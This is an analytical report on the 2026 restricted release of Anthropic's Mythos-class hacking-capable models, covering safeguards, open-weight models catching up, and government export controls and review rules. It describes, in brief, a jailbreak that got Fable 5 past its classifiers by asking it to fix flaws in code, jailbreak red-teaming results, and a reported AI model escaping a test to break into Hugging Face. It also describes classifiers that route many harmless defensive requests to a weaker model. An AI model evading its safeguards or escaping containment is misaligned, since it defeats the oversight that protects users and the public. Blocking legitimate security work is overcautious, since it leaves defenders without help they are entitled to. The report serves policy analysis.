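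Garrity also compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating for 89% of 198 flaws. Anthropic was paying those contractors, and maintainers may be inclined to play down flaws in their own work. The May figure of 62.4% lies between the two and suggests that perhaps a third or more of the flaws the model rated as serious were milder.

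The best-known individual case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in billions of phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes what happened in daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The Linux Foundation offered him access to Mythos Preview and he signed a contract, but nothing happened for weeks. Somebody else then ran a scan for him, and he received the report on 6 May, 29 days after the announcement.

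The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 176,000 lines of code. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives because the documentation already described the behaviour, and the team considered the fifth an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts the fifth as a false positive too. The report also described about 20 other bugs, clearly and with hardly any mistakes.

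Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than the AI tools he had already used. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone before Mythos Preview was used on curl. That made curl a hard test, and it is only one project. Its results are good evidence that a well-run project could get most of the benefit from tools already on sale, but such projects are unusual.

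Stenberg also reported that by the end of May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and that most were detailed and well founded. He was spending nearly all his time on them, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. Researchers were writing these reports with many different AI tools, so restricting one model did little to spare the maintainers, who were already busy when Anthropic's findings began to arrive.

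Project Glasswing seems to have helped large companies that had their own engineers and early access. It helped volunteers much less, at least in its first seven months.

### One model under two names

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strict safeguards. It sold the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview.

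| Model | First users | Requests about cyberattacks | Price per million tokens, input/output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | about 50 organisations | the model answers | $25/$125 |
| Fable 5, June | anyone | a weaker model answers | $10/$50 |
| Mythos 5, June | Mythos Preview users | the model answers | $10/$50 |

The safeguards on Fable 5 are classifiers like those Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. When they detect a risky request, Anthropic routes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notifies the user. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, most questions about biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers. Anthropic reported that it rerouted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

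In April, Anthropic said that it would release models of this class once its safeguards were good enough, and that it would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous model. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". But on 22 May, 18 days before the release, Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also noted how quickly the company's position had changed.

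It is very difficult to build a filter that lets a hospital's security team through but stops a criminal who asks the same question, and much easier to send nearly all such questions to a weaker model. Anthropic chose the easier design so that it could release sooner, and accepted that it would block some harmless requests. Biologists were affected most, because they got the weaker model for most of their work until Anthropic admitted them to a separate programme.

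There was also evidence that the classifiers worked. When testers didn't try to get round them, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks. Outsiders paid by Anthropic to look for jailbreaks found no universal one in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Another tester tried single harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and none succeeded. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first test. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably couldn't prevent such jailbreaks entirely and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. To help catch them, it began keeping all customers' requests to these models for 30 days.

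Three days after the release, the US government restricted exports of both models because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic suspended access to them until the restrictions ended on 30 June.

Patching of existing flaws had progressed much less than the safeguards. At the last count before the release, there were 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws in open-source software. Anthropic had never promised to wait for the patches, but it had justified Project Glasswing as a head start for defenders, and many of them had barely begun patching when the model was released.

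### What the 63 days measure

The delay varied by use. Programmers and office workers waited 63 days from 7 April for a public model of this class. The true delay was somewhat longer, because Anthropic's partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by then. It would be shorter if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the public in April. That is possible, since Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much as Fable 5, and even in June Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks because it was unsure of its capacity.

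As long as the classifiers held, the release of Fable 5 did not end the delay for attackers, who would still have to break the safeguards, steal the model or find an equivalent elsewhere. If the safeguards had failed immediately, defenders would have had only the 63 days. At the illustrative baseline rates in Commey's model, defenders finish first about a third of the time with a delay of that length, compared with 70% of the time with a full year. There is no sign in the patch counts that real defenders were any faster.

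Anthropic has continued to restrict the versions without these safeguards. In October 2026 it opened three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the one that suits their work. Its newest model of this kind, described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the price of Mythos Preview. Only vetted security teams and life scientists can buy it, while everyone else can use the same underlying model, with safeguards, as Fable 5.2.

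## How quickly others matched Mythos, and what attackers did

Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview depended on nobody else offering the same abilities. Within two days of the announcement, AISLE, a security company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, argued that much cheaper models already had many of those abilities. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* isolated the code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight inexpensive models, most of them open-weight.

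The better-known flaw had been in FreeBSD, an operating system that many servers run, for 17 years. It let a stranger take full control of any machine that offered a particular file-sharing service. Mythos Preview had found the flaw and built a working exploit without human help. Fort gave each model the single function (a short, self-contained part of a program) that contained the flaw, and explained where the function's data came from. All eight models found the flaw. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens, compared with at least $25 for Mythos Preview.

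The FreeBSD flaw is a fairly ordinary one, in which a program writes more data into a space than the space can hold. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is subtler because it depends on what happens when numbers grow too large for the program to compare properly. The prompt told the models to consider that kind of arithmetic, but only one of the eight, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, worked out the whole problem. Moonshot's Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had judged the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code secure.

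Fort concluded that no model is best at every security task, and that most of the value lies in the system around the model, which chooses the code to examine, checks the results and gets fixes accepted. AISLE had used such a system, with several companies' models, to find more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed. That record supports Fort's argument better than the eight-model test does, though AISLE profits if customers believe the argument.

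### Being shown the flaw and having to find it

Finding unknown flaws means searching thousands of functions, nearly all of them harmless, so a useful model must recognise safe code as well as dangerous code. After a reader raised this point, Fort gave six of the models the FreeBSD function before and after its repair, testing each version three times per model. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old version, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Only gpt-oss-120b made no mistakes.

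Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain serious flaws. A model that raises a false alarm on two thirds of the safe ones would report the ten real flaws along with about 6,700 imaginary ones. The rate should be lower on ordinary code, which resembles the flawed function less than the repaired one does, but even a 5% rate would produce about 500 false alarms to check. Fort accepted that such a model would overwhelm maintainers with false alarms and saw this as another reason to build a good system around it.

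Larger models weren't always better at this. Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short piece of code that looks dangerous but discards the user's input. Some small open-weight models analyzed it correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several OpenAI models did not. But the exercise comes from a well-known public collection, so it may have been in some models' training data.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, describes a more realistic test of the same two flaws. Semgrep gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts per file. In those 80 runs, no model gave a complete and correct account of either flaw. In three runs, a model named the right function as its main finding and explained part of the mistake. In another 18, a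 model mentioned the right function but put something else first. Semgrep's headline, that none of the models found the flaws, leaves out these partial successes.

The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then explained at least part of the mistake in every run. So AISLE had made the task much easier by choosing the code for the models.

But eight attempts are too few to show that a model can't find a flaw. A model with a 1% chance of finding it in each run will fail eight times in a row 92% of the time, yet will almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand runs, which is about how many Anthropic used to search OpenBSD. A patient user of cheap models might find the same flaws, if they can tell real flaws from false alarms. Semgrep also found that results were consistently better when conventional software selected suspicious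 code first, which supports Fort's emphasis on the system. AISLE later reported finding the FreeBSD flaw again with such a system and cheap models, but did not report finding the OpenBSD one.

AISLE therefore has a reasonable case that defenders could find many flaws without Mythos Preview. Its case is much weaker for exploits, which worried Anthropic more. Fort asked the models only to reason about an exploit, not to build one. They reasoned fluently, but none found Mythos Preview's solution to the hardest part, and Fort did not test the alternatives they suggested.

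### OpenAI's competing models

OpenAI offered a partial substitute, GPT-5.5. Epoch AI dates its general release to 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI limited its specialised security versions, GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted users under a trusted access programme, as Anthropic later did with Mythos 5.

Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview in its cybersecurity tests. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, GPT-5.5 took over "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, in three of ten attempts, as had the first version of Mythos Preview. The newer version that AISI tested in May did better and also took over a second network that GPT-5.5 could not.

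The difference was much greater in building exploits. ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark, tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview gained full control through 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5 through one or two. GPT-5.5 was therefore a decent substitute for Mythos in attacking a weak network but a poor one in writing difficult exploits.

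Epoch AI mentions sceptics who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and the model itself lacked the ability that worried Anthropic most, so its uneventful release is weak evidence of what an unrestricted Mythos Preview would have done.

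### Open-weight models in the summer of 2026

OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses GPT-5.5, but nobody can cut off a person who has downloaded an open-weight model. AISI therefore measures how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in July 2026 at four to seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

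AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest an expert with more than ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On The Last Ones, a network test, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI trusted the network result less because it had fewer networks than tasks and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it handled long jobs badly.

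GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on a network cost $46, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $1.19 but did not get as far.

These two had matched only closed models older than Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

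Moonshot's Kimi K3 soon partly matched Mythos. Moonshot made the model available as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table gives the results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), as updated in August.

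| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that took over the whole network | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| Chrome flaws exploited for full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps. It was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, and behind the first version of Mythos Preview, which averaged 22. But it succeeded completely once, so less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people with enough hardware could download a model that sometimes takes over a small, poorly defended network once it is inside. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

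In October, Epoch AI made a separate estimate using its own index of cybersecurity benchmarks. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI used different tests for its July figure, so the difference between the two estimates doesn't show that the gap had widened. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a four-month gap in overall ability, measured in May, so open-weight models may be further behind at hacking than they are in general.

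### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro for hosted use and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training, and promises the weights by 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the practice tasks for further training, but kept general programming. It did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

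Moonshot tested the effect on its own benchmark, in which models find and exploit software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

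Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This is roughly what one would expect if hacking ability comes mostly from general skill at programming and reasoning, as Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview.

Moonshot gave up some performance, which makes its concern more believable than a warning alone would. But its stated aim would still allow it to publish weights as good as the best closed model, but no better. Anyone who wanted a stronger open-weight model for hacking could apparently use DeepSeek's instead. Moonshot may also have been thinking about regulation, since China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before.

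AISI published its own results on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which calls the model the first open-weight one to reach Mythos 5's level. AISI used three new simulated networks with stronger security than its earlier ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports the number of successes.

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
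|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: antivirus on every machine, model starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: model starts outside, without a password | 1 of 10 | none, but one attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy: no deliberately planted way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, either model could be somewhat better than the other, but the average number of steps was also similar, so the two were at least roughly comparable. The networks had no human defenders, and neither model lost points for setting off alarms. AISI had to switch off the safeguards on Mythos 5, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing as Moonshot released it. Each successful attack by the Kimi model on the second network cost around $42.

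### How long the restriction lasted

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available as a hosted model 136 days later and published the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5. AISI concluded that its estimate of four to seven months had broadly held.

The test did not include Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic originally restricted. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement over Mythos Preview on cybersecurity benchmarks, so Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably at least as good as Mythos Preview at attacking networks. The table shows days since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

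| Date in 2026 | What people could use | Days after announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5, hosted, with safeguards | 16 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, hosted, with safeguards | 63 |
| about 27 July | Kimi K3's weights | about 111 |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, hosted | 199 |
| about 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | about 211 |

People who wanted to attack networks with a Mythos-class model on their own machines waited at most about seven months, slightly longer than the six months before anyone could download an equivalent of GPT-2. They may have waited less, since GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash were also strong. At the illustrative baseline rates in Commey's model, defenders with a seven-month window finish before attackers about 63% of the time, but the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws suggests that many real defenders were slower.

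The delay for exploit building is less certain, because AISI's December test did not cover it. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from repairs that were already public but had not yet reached users. Working from a repair is easier than finding a new flaw. Still, in the joint test a few months earlier, Kimi K3 had not gained full control through any of the 41 Chrome flaws. The browsers and conditions differ, but the two results suggest that open-weight models were catching up in exploit building as well.

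### Lambert's case against alarm

AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that people were too worried about open-weight models. He published the piece in his newsletter, Interconnects, the week Mythos Preview was announced. He pointed out that similar fears about GPT-2 and GPT-4 had passed. He estimated that running an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would take about 100 specialised processors and cost $10,000 a day, so few of the people able to download it could use it. He also thought it was dangerous for the world to depend on one private company for the security of essential software, and expected a country that banned open models to lose its influence over them.

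Lambert considered attacks on computer systems a more tangible risk than the earlier ones, and accepted that open-weight image generators had already let people make fake sexual images. He thought a delay of six to 18 months between closed and open models was a good balance because it gave people time to study each new ability.

The cost argument has not held up well. A company can run the weights on its own servers and sell access by the request, so an attacker doesn't need 100 processors. AISI's $42 attacks used this kind of hosted access. However, an attacker who uses a host loses some privacy, because the host can keep records, and the host can also cut them off.

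In early autumn Lambert went further and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. By then Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos "by all measures", and more than a month had passed with little public evidence of harm. He thought people who had predicted unprecedented damage were about to be proved wrong.

His evidence is weaker than he suggests. If Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months runs from the release of GLM-5.3, the model had only caught up with the best closed models from before Mythos Preview, so "by all measures" is too strong. A month is also a short time for attackers to adopt a new tool and for victims to notice. And defenders had been repairing software for months before attackers got GLM-5.3. A leak in April would have come before most of those repairs, so a quiet September can't show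 that it would have been harmless.

After a wave of critical flaws was disclosed in October, Lambert reconsidered his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stood by it but admitted that he was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive period of repair and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for it. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability rather than disaster, which seems a fair description of events so far.

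### Attacks since April 2026

Some people called that wave of disclosures "Black October". It included serious flaws in GitLab, a service that programmers use to manage code, and one known as PHP2Shell. Reports of hacks also increased, and Lambert cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert does not link the suspected theft to any particular AI model, and he notes that hackers had been robbing cryptocurrency companies for years.

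Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that by mid-August, suspected Chinese government hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, was repeating someone else's report. The paper's introduction doesn't name the country or the model, so it is unclear whether the hackers used a restricted, public or downloaded model. The July break-in at Hugging Face was different because an AI model carried it out after escaping from a test.

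A confirmed attack would not by itself show that the spread of Mythos-class models had done harm. Booz Allen notes that in autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign in which AI did nearly all the work. The hackers did this before Mythos Preview existed. To blame a newer model for an attack, investigators would need to know which model the attackers used and whether an older one would have been good enough.

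The developer of a hosted model may have records showing that a hacker used it to write an exploit, but Z.ai gets no such records when a hacker runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine. The victim may also be unable to tell from the exploit whether a model wrote it, or which one.

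## Governments begin to limit releases, June to December 2026

From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview, the company that built a model decided whether the public could use it. That changed on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic by letter from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier.

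The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

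### The jailbreak behind the order

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Defenders make such requests every day, so a filter that blocks them also blocks a lot of legitimate work.

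Commerce gave no details of its concern in the letter. The fullest public version of the government's case came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks compared the result of the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of press reports, adds that officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". In that account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model.

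Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak was reason enough for a recall. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

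Anthropic was defending its own product, but its comparison with other models is specific enough for Amazon or the government to refute if it is wrong. Still, officials could not have known on 12 June how much further the technique would go. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the order on roughly those grounds, as a way to stop a possible leak of dangerous abilities before settling the technical argument. That is a decent justification for a suspension of a few days, but it gets weaker with each week because comparing the model with others can't have taken long.

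Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. If Anthropic's warnings were partly a signal, the order was an unwelcome consequence that the company probably hadn't planned for.

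### Is answering a prompt an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The ban covered every foreigner in the world, which is much broader than the second ground suggests.

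American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore depended on whether someone who asks Fable 5 a question and reads the answer has received the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to say they have. The user never sees the model's weights or source code, and Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

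The export rules don't count it as an export when a foreigner in the United States receives a compiled program, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from it. This weakens an argument the government might make, that a foreign company could acquire the technology indirectly by training its own model on Fable's answers. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of software as outside its control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have that power.

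Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the order more plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer containing attack code might qualify. On that theory, Commerce could control the dangerous answers, but it could ban all the others only by showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

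An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### How the models came back

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when he exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the ban on Mythos 5. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved. Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

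*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions: Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials about serious jailbreaks.

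Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that nobody had explained what Anthropic had changed about foreigners' access. Apparently it had changed nothing, since users worldwide could log in again on 1 July. The government seems to have been concerned mainly about the safeguards, but used a rule about nationality because that was the rule it had.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

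While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls it the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. An anonymous source said the model's "Mythos-like" abilities prompted the request.

OpenAI's own results support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using only about a third as much output. GPT-5.5 had done much worse on that test, which involves building exploits for Chrome. But when OpenAI tested Sol on Firefox and the code underlying Chrome, it found flaws and parts of exploits but did not assemble a complete exploit by itself.

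The limited preview opened on 26 June. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that 20 partners got access. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback. Meanwhile CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders and foreign partners. The company released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July.

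No law required any of this. Under an executive order of 2 June, officials were to design a review that developers could join before releasing powerful models, but the order expressly ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing". OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, and it had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline. By late June, though, it had seen Commerce take a competitor's best product off the market in one evening, which made it uncomfortable to refuse a request.

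### What the delays bought

Anthropic slightly improved Fable 5's safeguards during the suspension by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless programming requests, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security. According to Anthropic, CAISI's testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, there was little to repair. Anthropic could also have trained the classifier while still selling the model, although Sacks's account, if accurate, suggests that it would not have hurried.

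Less evidence is available for GPT-5.6. OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by human experts during the preview, and Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking with officials, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports. He gave no figures. Before the preview opened, OpenAI had done its largest automated search for jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 processor-hours.

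Neither the government nor the companies have publicly named an attack that these delays prevented. The suspension probably did little to hinder anyone who wanted only what Amazon's technique produced, because cheaper models could produce it too. It may have stopped someone who had privately found a worse jailbreak, but thousands of hours of testing before the launch had found no universal one. The 13-day delay of GPT-5.6 kept a model that was better at building exploits from the public, but the version OpenAI eventually released also had safeguards, so the delay mattered mainly for people who could get around them.

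The harms are easier to identify. The public lost access to Fable 5 for about 18 days, and businesses that had built it into their products had to switch to a weaker model or stop. Vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Foreign defenders waited longer than the Americans on Lutnick's list, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore its international partners' access. Yet foreign and American defenders protect much of the same software, so a German company that fixes a flaw in a shared program also protects its American users.

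The order also showed foreign governments that Washington could shut off a service their companies relied on. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. If the EU does so, the US government will have less influence over the next dangerous model.

### From improvised orders to standing rules

The American and European authorities have since set up more regular arrangements, with very different legal force.

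| Date in 2026 | Measure | Binding? | Effect on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce letter to Anthropic | yes | Fable 5 offline for about 18 days |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 preview, at the White House's request | no | approved customers only, for 13 days |
| 2 August | European Commission's powers under the AI Act | yes | Commission can restrict or recall a model in the EU |
| 4 August | US review framework | no | up to 30 days of government testing |
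| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | no | audits, but no power to stop a release |

Officials finished the review framework promised in the June executive order by its 1 August deadline, according to Semafor, and presented it to companies three days later. They have not published it. Nolan (2026) reconstructed its contents from people who knew about the meeting in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, though one source said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review before release.

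The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which is strange because nobody can undo their release. The omission would make more sense if officials thought they had no influence over the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers how companies supervise themselves ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

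The signatories later agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline and still release a model that no auditor has examined.

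Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate general-purpose models and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them in the EU. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the fine in court. The Act can also apply to powerful open-weight models. By early December the Commission had not announced any order keeping a model off the European market, so it is hard to tell whether it would act quickly enough to matter.

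### Should governments be able to block a release?

Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to set standards and a procedure for doing so. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases. A few days before the June order, Amodei proposed such a power for models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Some members of Congress support a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put a civilian agency in charge.

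The best argument for such a law is that it would also bind a company's less careful competitors, which the company's own safety policy cannot do. Anthropic and OpenAI had both loosened their policies to account for such competitors. This argument depends little on the events of June.

Critics worry about how officials would use the power. The Trump administration was already in a public fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make selective enforcement harder, but they would help less if the tests stayed secret. The June executive order calls for a classified process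 to decide which models count as dangerous.

In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations from across the political spectrum warned that keeping the framework secret from all but the biggest laboratories could entrench those laboratories' products. They did not object to reviews themselves, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the letter, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" that would be arbitrary and burdensome.

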